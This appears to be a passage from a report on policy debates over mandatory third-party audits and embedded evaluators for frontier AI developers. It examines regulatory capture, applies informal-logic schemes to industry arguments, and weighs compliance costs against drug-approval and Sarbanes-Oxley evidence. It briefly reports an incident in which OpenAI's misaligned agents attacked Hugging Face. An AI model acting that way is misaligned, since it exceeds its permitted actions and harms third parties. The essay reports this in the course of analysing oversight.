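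Amodei made a more unusual proposal in his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these embedded evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. They would have much more access than METR and Redwood had during their six days at OpenAI. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

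Amodei said he changed his mind because AI systems had started to help build their successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what more capable misaligned agents might do. He also argued that companies would agree on common standards more easily if embedded evaluators could verify that each was following them. He conceded of Anthropic's own risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Developers' control over what they disclose is the central argument for outside review, and here it comes from the head of a company that would be reviewed.

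OpenAI backed a legal mandate a few days later. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, published on September 15, reported that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had endorsed the FRONTIER Act's proposal for independent audits of the largest developers. OpenAI had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Some later reports described OpenAI as supporting the whole act, but CBS reported more precisely that the company supports parts of the bill, including the audits.

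Companies can interpret their embedded-evaluator pledges as they choose, or withdraw them. In an essay following up on his September proposal, Amodei called for legislation requiring independently audited risk assessments and embedded evaluators. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and opposed letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both conditions, but wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, because protecting intellectual property was expensive and difficult. If he is right, the trade-secret objection still limits what reviewers see, even at companies that say they want reviewers.

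### Who steers the review

Critics who favor strong oversight fear that developers' support for mandatory review could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or bodies meant to restrain it. A company that expects some form of review has good reason to help design it, and may end up with a version that changes little about its practices.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety testing could lead legislators to turn to voluntary standards that companies control. Companies develop the tests and present the field as a rigorous but young science, which makes them the authorities on what counts as safe. As evidence, the paper quotes Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which he called the "nascency" of evaluation science a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". It also cites OpenAI's 2023 advice that governments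 should direct their efforts toward developing these "nascent" practices.

Yew and Judge's argument concerns how testing affects the politics of regulation. They do not claim that the tests are worthless or that the companies are insincere, and they made the argument before developers endorsed compulsory audits. A legally required audit is not self-regulation, but their concern still applies if the law lets the industry write the standard. Illinois already lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds, and a standards body designed by the leading companies could give the whole industry similar discretion.

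Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, so a standard written without them might be useless. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise. Private auditors would carry out the audits under the supervision of a nonprofit that could revoke their accreditation, and government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. Industry experts could then contribute to the standards without making the final decision.

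Capture can also harm competitors. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organization, warned of capture and "regulatory moats" in a paper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A regulatory moat is a set of rules that only established companies can afford to follow. a16z made much the same prediction in 2024 to defeat SB 1047. CDT also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may overlook harm to civil rights and liberties. An auditor could then approve a company without checking whether its models discriminate.

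Developers can also influence auditors by paying them. Brundage and colleagues cite the scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in that position, since there are only a handful of frontier developers. The Illinois rule that fees may not depend on the result helps, but a developer that dislikes this year's report could still hire a different auditor next year. Anthropic's June framework goes further by proposing a system for rating and assigning evaluators, which would stop developers from shopping for the most lenient one. This is the most direct answer to the critics among the developers' proposals described here, although much would depend on who runs the system.

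The value of outside review also depends on what happens after a bad finding. Miranda Bogen, who directs the CDT's AI Governance Lab and co-wrote its September paper, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She named measurement standards, ways to inform affected outsiders of a failed check, a duty to fix the fault, and clear rules on who is responsible for what. Without these, she warned, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". Anthropic's framework would provide some of the missing enforcement by giving the authorities power to block a risky model. An embedded evaluator working under a voluntary pledge can only report what the company is doing wrong.

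Mowshowitz doubts that even audited risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He claims that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it takes more seriously. An auditor who checked only the legal document could then find full compliance and still learn little about how the company makes decisions.

These criticisms are about the design of a mandate, and most of the critics want more oversight. An opponent who uses them to argue against any audit law has to show that the defects can't be fixed, or that a weak audit is worse than none. A weak audit could be worse if a favorable report from a captive auditor gave customers confidence they would not otherwise have had.

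### Which premises supporters have given up

The earlier arguments against review are meant to show that a legislature should not mandate it. A company that wants Congress to require audits rejects that conclusion, at least for the kind of audits it supports and the developers they would cover. To be consistent, it must also reject the premise that the costs and dangers of review outweigh its benefits.

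A developer that supports mandatory review can still hold weaker versions of most of the arguments against it. For example, it can say that audits are expensive and small companies should be exempt, or that auditors should see trade secrets only under strict conditions. But it can't consistently say that sharing any sensitive files with auditors creates more danger than the audit removes, or that nobody can check anything useful about a frontier developer. It may well think the science is too immature for auditors to judge whether precautions are adequate, and support only checks on whether a company keeps its promises.

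Supporters of a new federal duty have given up only part of the premise about existing measures. They accept that present arrangements are not enough, but can still believe that the federal government should act and the states should not. OpenAI's position has therefore changed less than it appears. Its 2024 letter asked for federal rules and did not mention auditors, so its support for federal audits in 2026 does not contradict that letter.

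Anthropic has moved further. In 2024 it objected to letting the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred, but its 2026 framework would let the authorities block a model for being too risky. The positions are compatible if the danger has grown or the tests have improved since 2024, and Amodei argues that the danger has grown. But the company can no longer argue that enforcement before harm is wrong in principle.

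These concessions commit only the companies that made them. Start-up investors and publishers of open-weight models can keep every premise of their 2024 arguments, and may even see the large developers' support as confirmation that audits favor large developers. If they are right, audits could still be worth requiring, because a rule can benefit both the public and the companies that lobbied for it.

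The pledges to embed evaluators commit companies to less than supporting a law does, because a company can consistently invite outsiders in and oppose any duty to do so. OpenAI has gone further by endorsing the audit provision of a federal bill. It could still oppose the next state audit law on jurisdictional grounds, or object to how the law defines adequate safety. But it would struggle to argue, as the BSA did in 2025, that relying on third-party audits is premature.

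## How scholars of argument test such claims

People with a financial stake argue both for and against mandatory review, and several companies have changed their position, so who supports a claim is a poor guide to its merit. Informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language, offers better ways to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* cites the view that the field's two key tasks are extracting arguments from ordinary prose and working out how strong they are.

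### Validity, soundness and persuasion

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose someone argues that legislatures should reject any law that slows innovation, that an audit law would slow innovation, and that legislatures should therefore reject an audit law. This argument is valid because anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. It is probably not sound, because the first premise would also require legislatures to reject laws that mandate safety testing of new drugs.

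A persuasive argument is one that convinces its audience. Legislators may accept a bad argument because it comes from a large employer in their district, or reject a sound one because they cannot follow it.

The opponents' case against mandatory review, written out as six premises, is not quite valid, because someone could accept all six and still think a state audit would do more good than harm. Opponents also need the premise that the costs and dangers outweigh the benefits. That is the main point in dispute, so leaving it out makes the case look stronger than it is.

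Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, applied this method to a related debate. They restated the popular complaint that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does today as two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects, including more hype and investment and a dominant role for technology executives in policy debates. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms.

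The restated argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had attracted the money, which then led to more worry. They added that even if the talk had brought in money, some of it could pay for work on present problems. Their method works just as well on arguments against audits, although their paper is not about outside review.

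### Arguments from bad consequences

Few policy arguments are valid in the strict sense, because they rest on predictions that could turn out wrong. The philosopher Douglas Walton sorted these looser arguments into schemes, or common patterns of everyday reasoning. Godden and Walton (2007) explain that using a scheme successfully creates a presumption in favor of the conclusion, and an objector then has to respond. The presumption is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it.

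Walton, in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, sets out the scheme that opponents of AI laws use most. Slightly reworded, it has one premise and a conclusion:

- Premise: If we do A, bad consequences will plausibly follow.
- Conclusion: We should not do A.

A doctor argues this way when she tells a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued the same way in August 2024, when it told Governor Newsom it feared SB 1047 would "stifle" American progress in AI.

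Walton attaches three critical questions to the scheme:

1. How likely are the consequences?
2. What evidence supports the prediction?
3. Are there good consequences to set against the bad ones?

An argument falls into doubt if the person making it can't answer a critical question. Walton and Godden, in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, list how merely asking such a question affects the burden of proof as an unsolved problem. If asking were always enough, a legislator could dismiss any forecast by repeatedly demanding more evidence.

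Walton relates the scheme to practical reasoning, in which someone has a goal and chooses a means of reaching it. The critical questions for such reasoning include whether another action would reach the same goal and which action would be most efficient. These questions apply when a company says that it shares a state's safety goals but wants Congress to pursue them.

Some textbooks treat argument from consequences as a fallacy. *Commentary on Feteris* (Walton, 2003) gives the example of arguing that the United States was in the right in its war with Mexico because questioning this would be unpatriotic and would comfort the country's enemies. The effects of doubting a claim have no bearing on whether it is true. Walton thinks the mistake comes from shifting between two discussions, one about who was in the right and another about what people should say in public. Similarly, a developer can't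 show that its model is safe by pointing out that a bad audit report would frighten investors. But the investors' reaction is relevant if legislators are deciding whether to publish such reports.

Walton also distinguishes warnings from threats, in which the speaker promises to bring about the bad consequence. An economist who predicts that companies will leave California is giving a warning, while a company that says it will leave if the bill passes is making a threat. Threats can be reasonable in a negotiation, but they don't help anyone decide whether a bill is good.

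### Slippery slopes

People often call any argument from bad consequences a slippery slope, which can put the person making it unfairly on the defensive. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) defines the term much more narrowly. In such an argument, someone is considering a first step that looks minor but would lead to further steps and then into a gray zone. At some point in that zone, which she can't identify in advance, she would lose the ability to stop, and catastrophe would follow. The argument must also include what Walton calls a driver, something that pushes her along, such as legal precedent or changing public opinion.

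His main example is a father who warns his daughter never to try heroin. Pleasure would lead her to use it again, and dependence would later keep her from quitting. The argument is reasonable because the father can explain how each stage leads to the next.

In the debate over SB 1047, a16z's fear that regulators would widen the law's scope over time comes close to a slippery slope argument, in which a law for the largest developers would lead to one for medium-sized companies and finally to one that start-ups could not survive. To complete the argument, a16z would have to explain what drives the widening and why legislators could not stop once they saw the damage.

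One of Walton's most important critical questions for a slippery slope argument is whether anyone can draw a clear line through the gray zone. A revenue threshold in a statute is such a line, and it is firmer than one an agency may revise. California's legislators raised their threshold while amending SB 53, which helped the companies, and they could still lower it. But unless the legislators would lose control of the process, a16z's fear is an ordinary argument from consequences. Critics should answer it as one and avoid adding steps the firm never mentioned, since Walton warns that this risks attacking a straw man.

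Philosophers disagree about how useful slippery slope arguments are. Walton, as van der Burg summarizes his view, holds that they vary in strength but are rarely outright fallacious. Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, accepts that some are cogent but advises against using them in moral and political debate, because people mainly use them to defend the status quo by making others fear change.

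### Attacks on a speaker's interests

One reply to a16z or OpenAI is to point out how much money it has at stake. This is an ad hominem, an argument against the speaker. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock defines the circumstantial version as alleging that a position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. Introductory textbooks usually treat this as a fallacy, but Hitchcock argues that there is no such fallacy. According to Scientific American, Walton regards ad hominem fallacies as corruptions of good arguments.

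Pointing out a speaker's bias can be a good argument, because a biased person is less likely to have weighed the evidence on both sides, and that is a reason to give their conclusion less credit. *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme* treats the circumstantial ad hominem as defeasible (open to being overturned), with its own critical questions. Two useful questions are whether the speaker is really biased, which takes more than an interest in the outcome, and whether listeners depend on the speaker's judgment at all.

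A speaker's interests matter when readers have to take the speaker's word. If a developer says that an audit would occupy 20 engineers for a month but provides no records, readers have good reason to doubt the figure, because the developer benefits from a high one. Once it provides the timesheets, readers can check those instead. Palomar College's teaching page *Ad Hominem* similarly says that judges should withdraw from cases that affect their own interests, but that a speaker's job in a munitions factory does not refute his argument for a larger military budget.

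Critics of AI companies can easily make too much of the profit motive. It is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it can't show that a company's claims are false. The same applies to the other side. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Anyone can check their argument about the causes of AI investment, so his job would be a poor reason to dismiss it.

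*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) discusses attacks that go further and claim that someone's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view. An example would be telling OpenAI that it has no right to an opinion on audits because its agents attacked Hugging Face. Legislators who accepted this argument would lose the testimony of people who know how the attack happened.

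A charge of inconsistency can be fairer. If a company tells Congress that audits are practical but tells a state that they are impossible, it has to give up one of the claims, although the inconsistency doesn't show which is wrong.

### Burden of proof and strategic maneuvering

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two Dutch scholars of argument, developed a theory called pragma-dialectics. It treats an argument as part of a discussion between people who want to settle a disagreement on its merits. The theory sets rules for such a discussion and defines a fallacy as a move that breaks one of them. Participants may not prevent each other from stating or doubting a view. They must defend their own views when asked, and may only attack views their opponent actually holds.

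The burden of proof is the duty to defend one's view. Supporters of an audit bill claim that it would improve on existing law, so they have to give reasons. An opponent can doubt this without having to prove anything, but has to support any separate claim, such as a prediction that engineers will leave the state.

Walton distinguishes the burden of persuasion, which applies to a whole discussion, from the evidential burden, which arises when someone makes a particular claim. He notes that discussions about what to do appear to have no overall burden of the usual kind. But a legislature has a default, because a bill without enough votes fails. Opponents of a bill can therefore win by creating doubt, even if nobody has shown that current arrangements are safe. Supporters can reply that this favors the companies, which hold most of the evidence about what their models do and what an audit would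 cost.

People in real debates want to win as well as to be reasonable. Van Eemeren and his colleague Peter Houtlosser used the term "strategic maneuvering" for the effort to do both. A speaker chooses the most favorable points available, adapts them to the audience and presents them in effective language. In OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, Jason Kwon concentrated on federal authority and said little about the bill's safety duties. He warned a California senator of danger to the state's economy and called state regulation a "patchwork".

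Strategic maneuvering is not unfair in itself. It "derails", in the theory's term, only when a speaker breaks a rule of reasonable discussion. Senator Wiener accused OpenAI of avoiding the issue when he replied that its letter criticized no provision of his bill, but asking whether a state is the right authority breaks no rule.

### Patterns in arguments against reform

Other writers have collected the arguments people use to resist reform. None of them was writing about AI audits, so matching their categories to claims about AI takes some interpretation, and another reader might sort the claims differently.

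The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's *Book of Fallacies* (1824) includes fallacies of danger, used to frighten people away from discussing a measure, and fallacies of delay, used to postpone the discussion in the hope of avoiding it. In one fallacy of danger, which Bentham calls distrust, a speaker finds little wrong with a proposal but warns that worse ones lie behind it. The fear that a narrow audit law will lead to a broad one is an example.

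Bentham listed "Wait a little, this is not the time" among the fallacies of delay, and attributed it to people who oppose a measure but are afraid or ashamed to say so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements "premature", and the BSA later said the same of relying on third-party audits. Legislators can tell a real reason for waiting from an excuse by asking what would have to happen for the time to be right. If an opponent names a condition, such as an agreed system for accrediting auditors, legislators can work toward it.

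The economist Albert Hirschman found three recurring arguments in two centuries of opposition to political and social reform. His book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) calls them theses, and a16z's letter on SB 1047 contains a version of each:

- Perversity: the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. a16z's warning about padded risk disclosures is an example.
- Futility: the reform will make no difference. The firm told Wiener that his bill "will not achieve its intended goals".
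- Jeopardy: the reform will endanger something valuable that people have already achieved. The letter warns that the bill would weaken the country's position as "the global leader in technology".

Hirschman pointed out that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile, because the first depends on a reform having powerful effects and the second on it having hardly any. a16z could answer that a law may badly damage business while doing nothing to prevent catastrophes.

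Hirschman found matching faults among reformers. They tend to assume that reforms always strengthen one another. Supporters of AI review would make this mistake if they forgot that a duty to publish audit findings might make employees less candid with auditors. Reformers also tend to claim that disaster will follow unless people act at once. Dario Amodei argues this way when he says that AI advances quickly while legislation moves very slowly, though he may well be right. Reformers also tend to believe that history is on their side. Someone who called AI audits inevitable because banks and drug companies already face outside checks would be reasoning this way. Hirschman advised examining the risks of both action and inaction, without treating either as certain.

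Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) developed a more recent typology in *Discourses of climate delay*, which covers arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They drafted a list from their own knowledge as researchers, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from four countries. The final list has 12 kinds of argument in four groups, and each group is a way of answering no to a basic question. The last column of the table adds similar claims about AI.

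| Group | Question | Climate example | Similar claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our responsibility to act? | A British politician objects to closing factories in a country with 1.8 percent of global emissions | OpenAI: the federal government should regulate frontier models |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Are transformative changes necessary? | A German party favors efficiency and refuses to prescribe behavior | OpenAI: leading laboratories have already made voluntary commitments |
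| Emphasize the downsides | Is action desirable, given its costs? | A German minister warns against putting prosperity and jobs at risk | U.S. Chamber of Commerce: the bill would stifle American progress |
| Surrender | Is success still possible? | A newspaper article calls ending carbon emissions within ten years "scarcely imaginable" | a16z: auditors lack standard metrics and benchmarks |

The match in the last row is loose, because a16z was describing the state of the science in 2024 and did not say that auditing would never work. More generally, Lamb and colleagues could take for granted that the world needs to cut emissions, but people still dispute whether audits would prevent much harm from AI. An argument for doing less about AI, or for acting later, may therefore turn out to be right.

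Political arguments can also depend heavily on single words. In a 1980 article, the rhetorician Michael Calvin McGee called words such as "liberty" and "equality" ideographs. These are abstract terms for goals that a community shares but has never clearly defined. Speakers can use them to justify a great deal because hardly anyone wants to oppose them.

In letters about AI laws, "innovation" works much like an ideograph, a political term that wins assent without being defined. Jason Kwon of OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation, but never said what he meant by the word or how to measure it. He could have meant new models, new companies or new medicines, and a rule that delays a model's release by a month may not affect the companies or medicines. The word has not always won assent. Bentham listed "No innovation!" as a cry of people who opposed reform and associated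 the word with disorder. Supporters of review have their own ideographs, such as "safety" and "transparency", and should also define them.

### Why a match does not refute an argument

An argument can fit any of these patterns and still be correct. Some reforms do backfire, and some are premature. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that arguments for delay often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. The committee handling SB 53 took the complaint that AI auditing is immature seriously enough to delay the bill's audit clause.

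Arguments with the same label can also differ in important ways. A trade association that wants accredited auditors first and a company that never wants an audit may both say "not yet". To tell delay from refusal, legislators have to look at the conditions each sets and what it does once someone has met them.

*Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) describes three ways in which advocates of climate action can also delay it, including insisting on nothing less than transformational change. Supporters of AI review would make a similar mistake if they rejected audits of a company's promises because those audits can't yet rule out deliberate deception.

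### Testing a sentence from OpenAI's letter

In his letter to Wiener, Kwon wrote that SB 1047 "would threaten that growth, slow the pace of innovation", and he predicted that it would also "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" for better opportunities. By "that growth" he meant the growth that AI was bringing to California's economy. In the next sentence he concluded that federal policies, rather than state ones, should protect America's lead in AI. With its unstated premises added, the argument runs as follows:

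1. If SB 1047 becomes law, it will threaten California's growth, slow innovation and drive away engineers and entrepreneurs. (Stated)
2. The harm from these effects would outweigh the bill's benefits. (Unstated)
3. Federal policies could protect the public with less harm. (Partly stated in the next sentence)
4. A legislature should reject a bill that does more harm than good when a better alternative is available. (Unstated)

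Conclusion: California should reject SB 1047.

In this form the argument is valid. The letter does not state the second premise, so attributing it to Kwon may be a straw man. But Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on safe development. Since he accepted the goal, he needed some reason to think that this way of pursuing it would do too much harm.

Kwon's argument fits the scheme called argument from negative consequences. It is not a slippery slope, because he described no point at which California would lose control. It is a warning rather than a threat, since he did not say that OpenAI would leave. Even so, AI companies decide where many of these engineers work, so they could help make his prediction come true.

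Kwon was more confident than the people he cited that these consequences would follow. He wrote that the bill "would" have these effects. Representative Lofgren had written of a "real risk", and according to the letter, other members of Congress had warned that the bill "could" stifle innovation.

The letter's evidence is these politicians' opinions. Lofgren's carries some weight because her committee deals with AI. But the passage Kwon quoted is about where companies incorporate and release their models, not where engineers live. The letter contains no figures, and Kwon does not say which of the bill's duties would persuade an engineer to move.

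Kwon's three predictions would each need different evidence. To show that the bill would slow innovation, OpenAI could publish records of how long outside tests had delayed its earlier releases. To test whether engineers would leave California, researchers could compare employment there before and after a similar law with employment in states without one, since people also leave for other reasons, such as the price of housing. They would also have to check whether moving would help a company. It would not if the law covers everyone who offers models in the state. Growth would be the hardest to test because many other things affect it. Figures on investment in new AI companies might be the best substitute.

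These losses have to be weighed mainly against the accidents and attacks that the bill might have prevented, which the letter does not estimate. Records of dangerous faults that outside testers found in time for developers to fix would help with such an estimate, although they could not show how often a fault would have led to a catastrophe. A legislator would still have to compare a fairly likely delay with a small reduction in the chance of a disaster.

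Scholars also test practical reasoning by asking whether a better alternative existed. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and strengthened AI education, but none would have required developers to take any safety measure. The premise about federal policies was therefore largely a prediction that Congress would later pass something stronger. Evidence for that prediction would have to come from Congress's record on technology laws, and more than two years later, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

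Kwon's argument was thus of a reasonable kind, but he gave little support for it. His prediction may still be correct. The governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can observe its effects, and the best available evidence has to come from other laws and industries.

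## Would review slow innovation or hand the lead to China?

In his letter on SB 1047, Jason Kwon predicted that the bill would slow innovation but gave no figures. Such predictions usually combine the claims that compliance costs money, that review delays useful products, and that delay lets a rival overtake. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an audit can be expensive without delaying any release, and a country's developers can release a model a month late and still be ahead.

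### What compliance costs

Start-up investors have the best version of the cost argument. Much of the work in an audit is the same whatever the company's size, because someone has to document procedures, collect records and answer the auditor's questions. A start-up that assigns two of its 20 engineers to this work loses a tenth of its technical staff, while two engineers are a tiny share of the staff at a company with thousands. The start-up may then drop a product it would otherwise have built, and because nobody ever sees that product, the loss doesn't appear in any account of the law's cost.

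Legislators have mostly dealt with this by exempting small companies. The Illinois audit duty, for example, exempts developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less. Anthropic's June framework would cover a company with very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test matters because a well-funded laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has much revenue, and the Illinois audit duty would not cover such a company.

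Small firms may still bear some of the burden indirectly. Many build their products on a large developer's model, and that developer can pass on its costs through prices and contract terms. Baker Botts advises companies that depend on advanced AI tools to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers now, because these duties will probably affect future contracts.

There are few good estimates of what a frontier developer would pay. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. These figures are for products such as hiring software and predate the Code of Practice by four years, so they are a poor guide to what the code costs OpenAI or Google. For the outside investigation of the Hugging Face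 incident, METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models at about $400,000, which gives a rough idea of one expense. But that was a single investigation, and the figure excludes staff time at both organizations.

Financial auditing provides better measurements. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and requires larger companies to get an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The outside audit resembles the Illinois audit, which also covers internal controls.

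Regulators underestimated the cost at first. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected managers' part of the work to cost an average of $91,000 per company each year. Two years later, Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion, which had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. The figures are not directly comparable, because the SEC left out auditors' fees and averaged over many smaller companies, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Costs fell after regulators told auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the riskiest controls. An SEC study published in 2009 found that the average yearly cost for companies with an outside audit had dropped from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

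Small companies had the most reason to complain. The economist Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the duty began, and found that compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously but reduced the market value of small firms. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares from the outside audit. But exemptions can give companies a reason to stay small. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies deliberately stayed below the threshold, partly by investing less.

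The audits also seem to have done some good. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies with audited controls. The exempt companies were smaller and may have had weaker accounting anyway, so this comparison can't prove that the audits prevented errors. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that between 2007 and 2014, exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees, but that unreported weaknesses in their controls cost $719 million in lost earnings and led investors to overvalue the companies by a further $935 million.

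If an AI audit cost as much as the first year of Section 404, a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend a little under 1 percent of its revenue on it. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend nearly all of it, which is a good reason to keep the threshold. Early AI audits could be several times more expensive because they need scarce specialists and secure computers and have no settled methods. At ten times the price, an audit would cost the developer at the threshold about 9 percent of its revenue. That would be a serious burden for that developer, but a much lighter one for the market leaders.

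The fee may also matter less than the engineers' time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work in 2026, then more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Anthropic chose to do this, and most of the work was repair rather than paperwork. An auditor who found the same problems would create the same demand for staff. Opponents can fairly attribute this demand to review, provided they also count the repairs as a benefit.

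The largest developers seem to think they can hire an auditor without falling behind. At a White House meeting on December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire one by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### The harm done by waiting

A better model may help a doctor recognize a rare disease or a hospital repair its software before criminals attack. If review delays the model by a month, some patients get a worse diagnosis and some hospitals lose their data. These people will probably never know that the delay harmed them. The public will blame a reviewer who approves a dangerous model, but hardly anyone will blame one who holds back a useful model for a few extra weeks. Reviewers therefore have a reason to be slower than they should be.

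The best-known evidence that review slows innovation comes from medicine. Since 1938, American law had required proof that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 Congress added a requirement to prove that they worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the change, but only about 16 a year afterward. He used a statistical model to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law, and concluded that the law had caused the fall. He thought patients had gained little, because few had been wasting money on useless drugs. He estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all their drug purchases.

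Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins (1975) criticized Peltzman's statistical methods. Critics also pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries were getting fewer new drugs too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) addressed this by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. The American law therefore probably reduced innovation, though by less than a simple before-and-after count of new drugs suggests.

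Peltzman studied the effect of a requirement that Congress added to an existing drug safety review in 1962. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. An American official had kept the drug off the market under the older safety law, so that protection did not come from the 1962 requirement. Frontier AI developers in the United States have no general duty to pass a safety review before release. An industry's first review may catch more problems than a second one, in which case Peltzman's result would make AI review look worse than it is.

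Later changes in drug approval showed that delay depends heavily on staffing. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe took at most 56,000. This supports the industry's claim that slow review kills people, but also suggests that legislators can remove much of the harm by paying for enough reviewers.

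The United States has not done this for AI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the government's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubt that the center could review every model on time. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each review lasted 90 days, the center would have to run about six at once. Otherwise models would wait in a queue, and the delay for companies would be longer than the official review period.

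The case for review is stronger for AI models than for medicines in one respect, because most AI users can keep using the previous model during a delay and lose only the improvement. A patient with an untreatable disease has no treatment until a new drug arrives. The difference is smaller when the new AI model can do something important that no older model could.

More importantly, many forms of review do not delay a release. Under the Illinois law, for example, a developer may release models between its yearly audits. Anthropic's draft federal bill would allow the government to stop a release, but only if it persuades a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe.

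Some recent bills would make developers wait. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing system in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a draft called the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company could use them even internally. Delay is a strong objection to either bill if the reviews are badly staffed. Critics who make the same objection to a yearly compliance audit need to explain how it would cause delay, for example by showing that engineers would have to stop work on a launch to answer the auditor's questions.

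So far, outside testers have usually had little time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, compared with six months for one tester of GPT-4. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that under the federal government's voluntary program, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deeper audit of a company's practices takes months, but much of that work can go on while the company trains and sells its models.

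Developers imposed longer delays on themselves in the same year. In late November, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so the delay risked disappointing new investors. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

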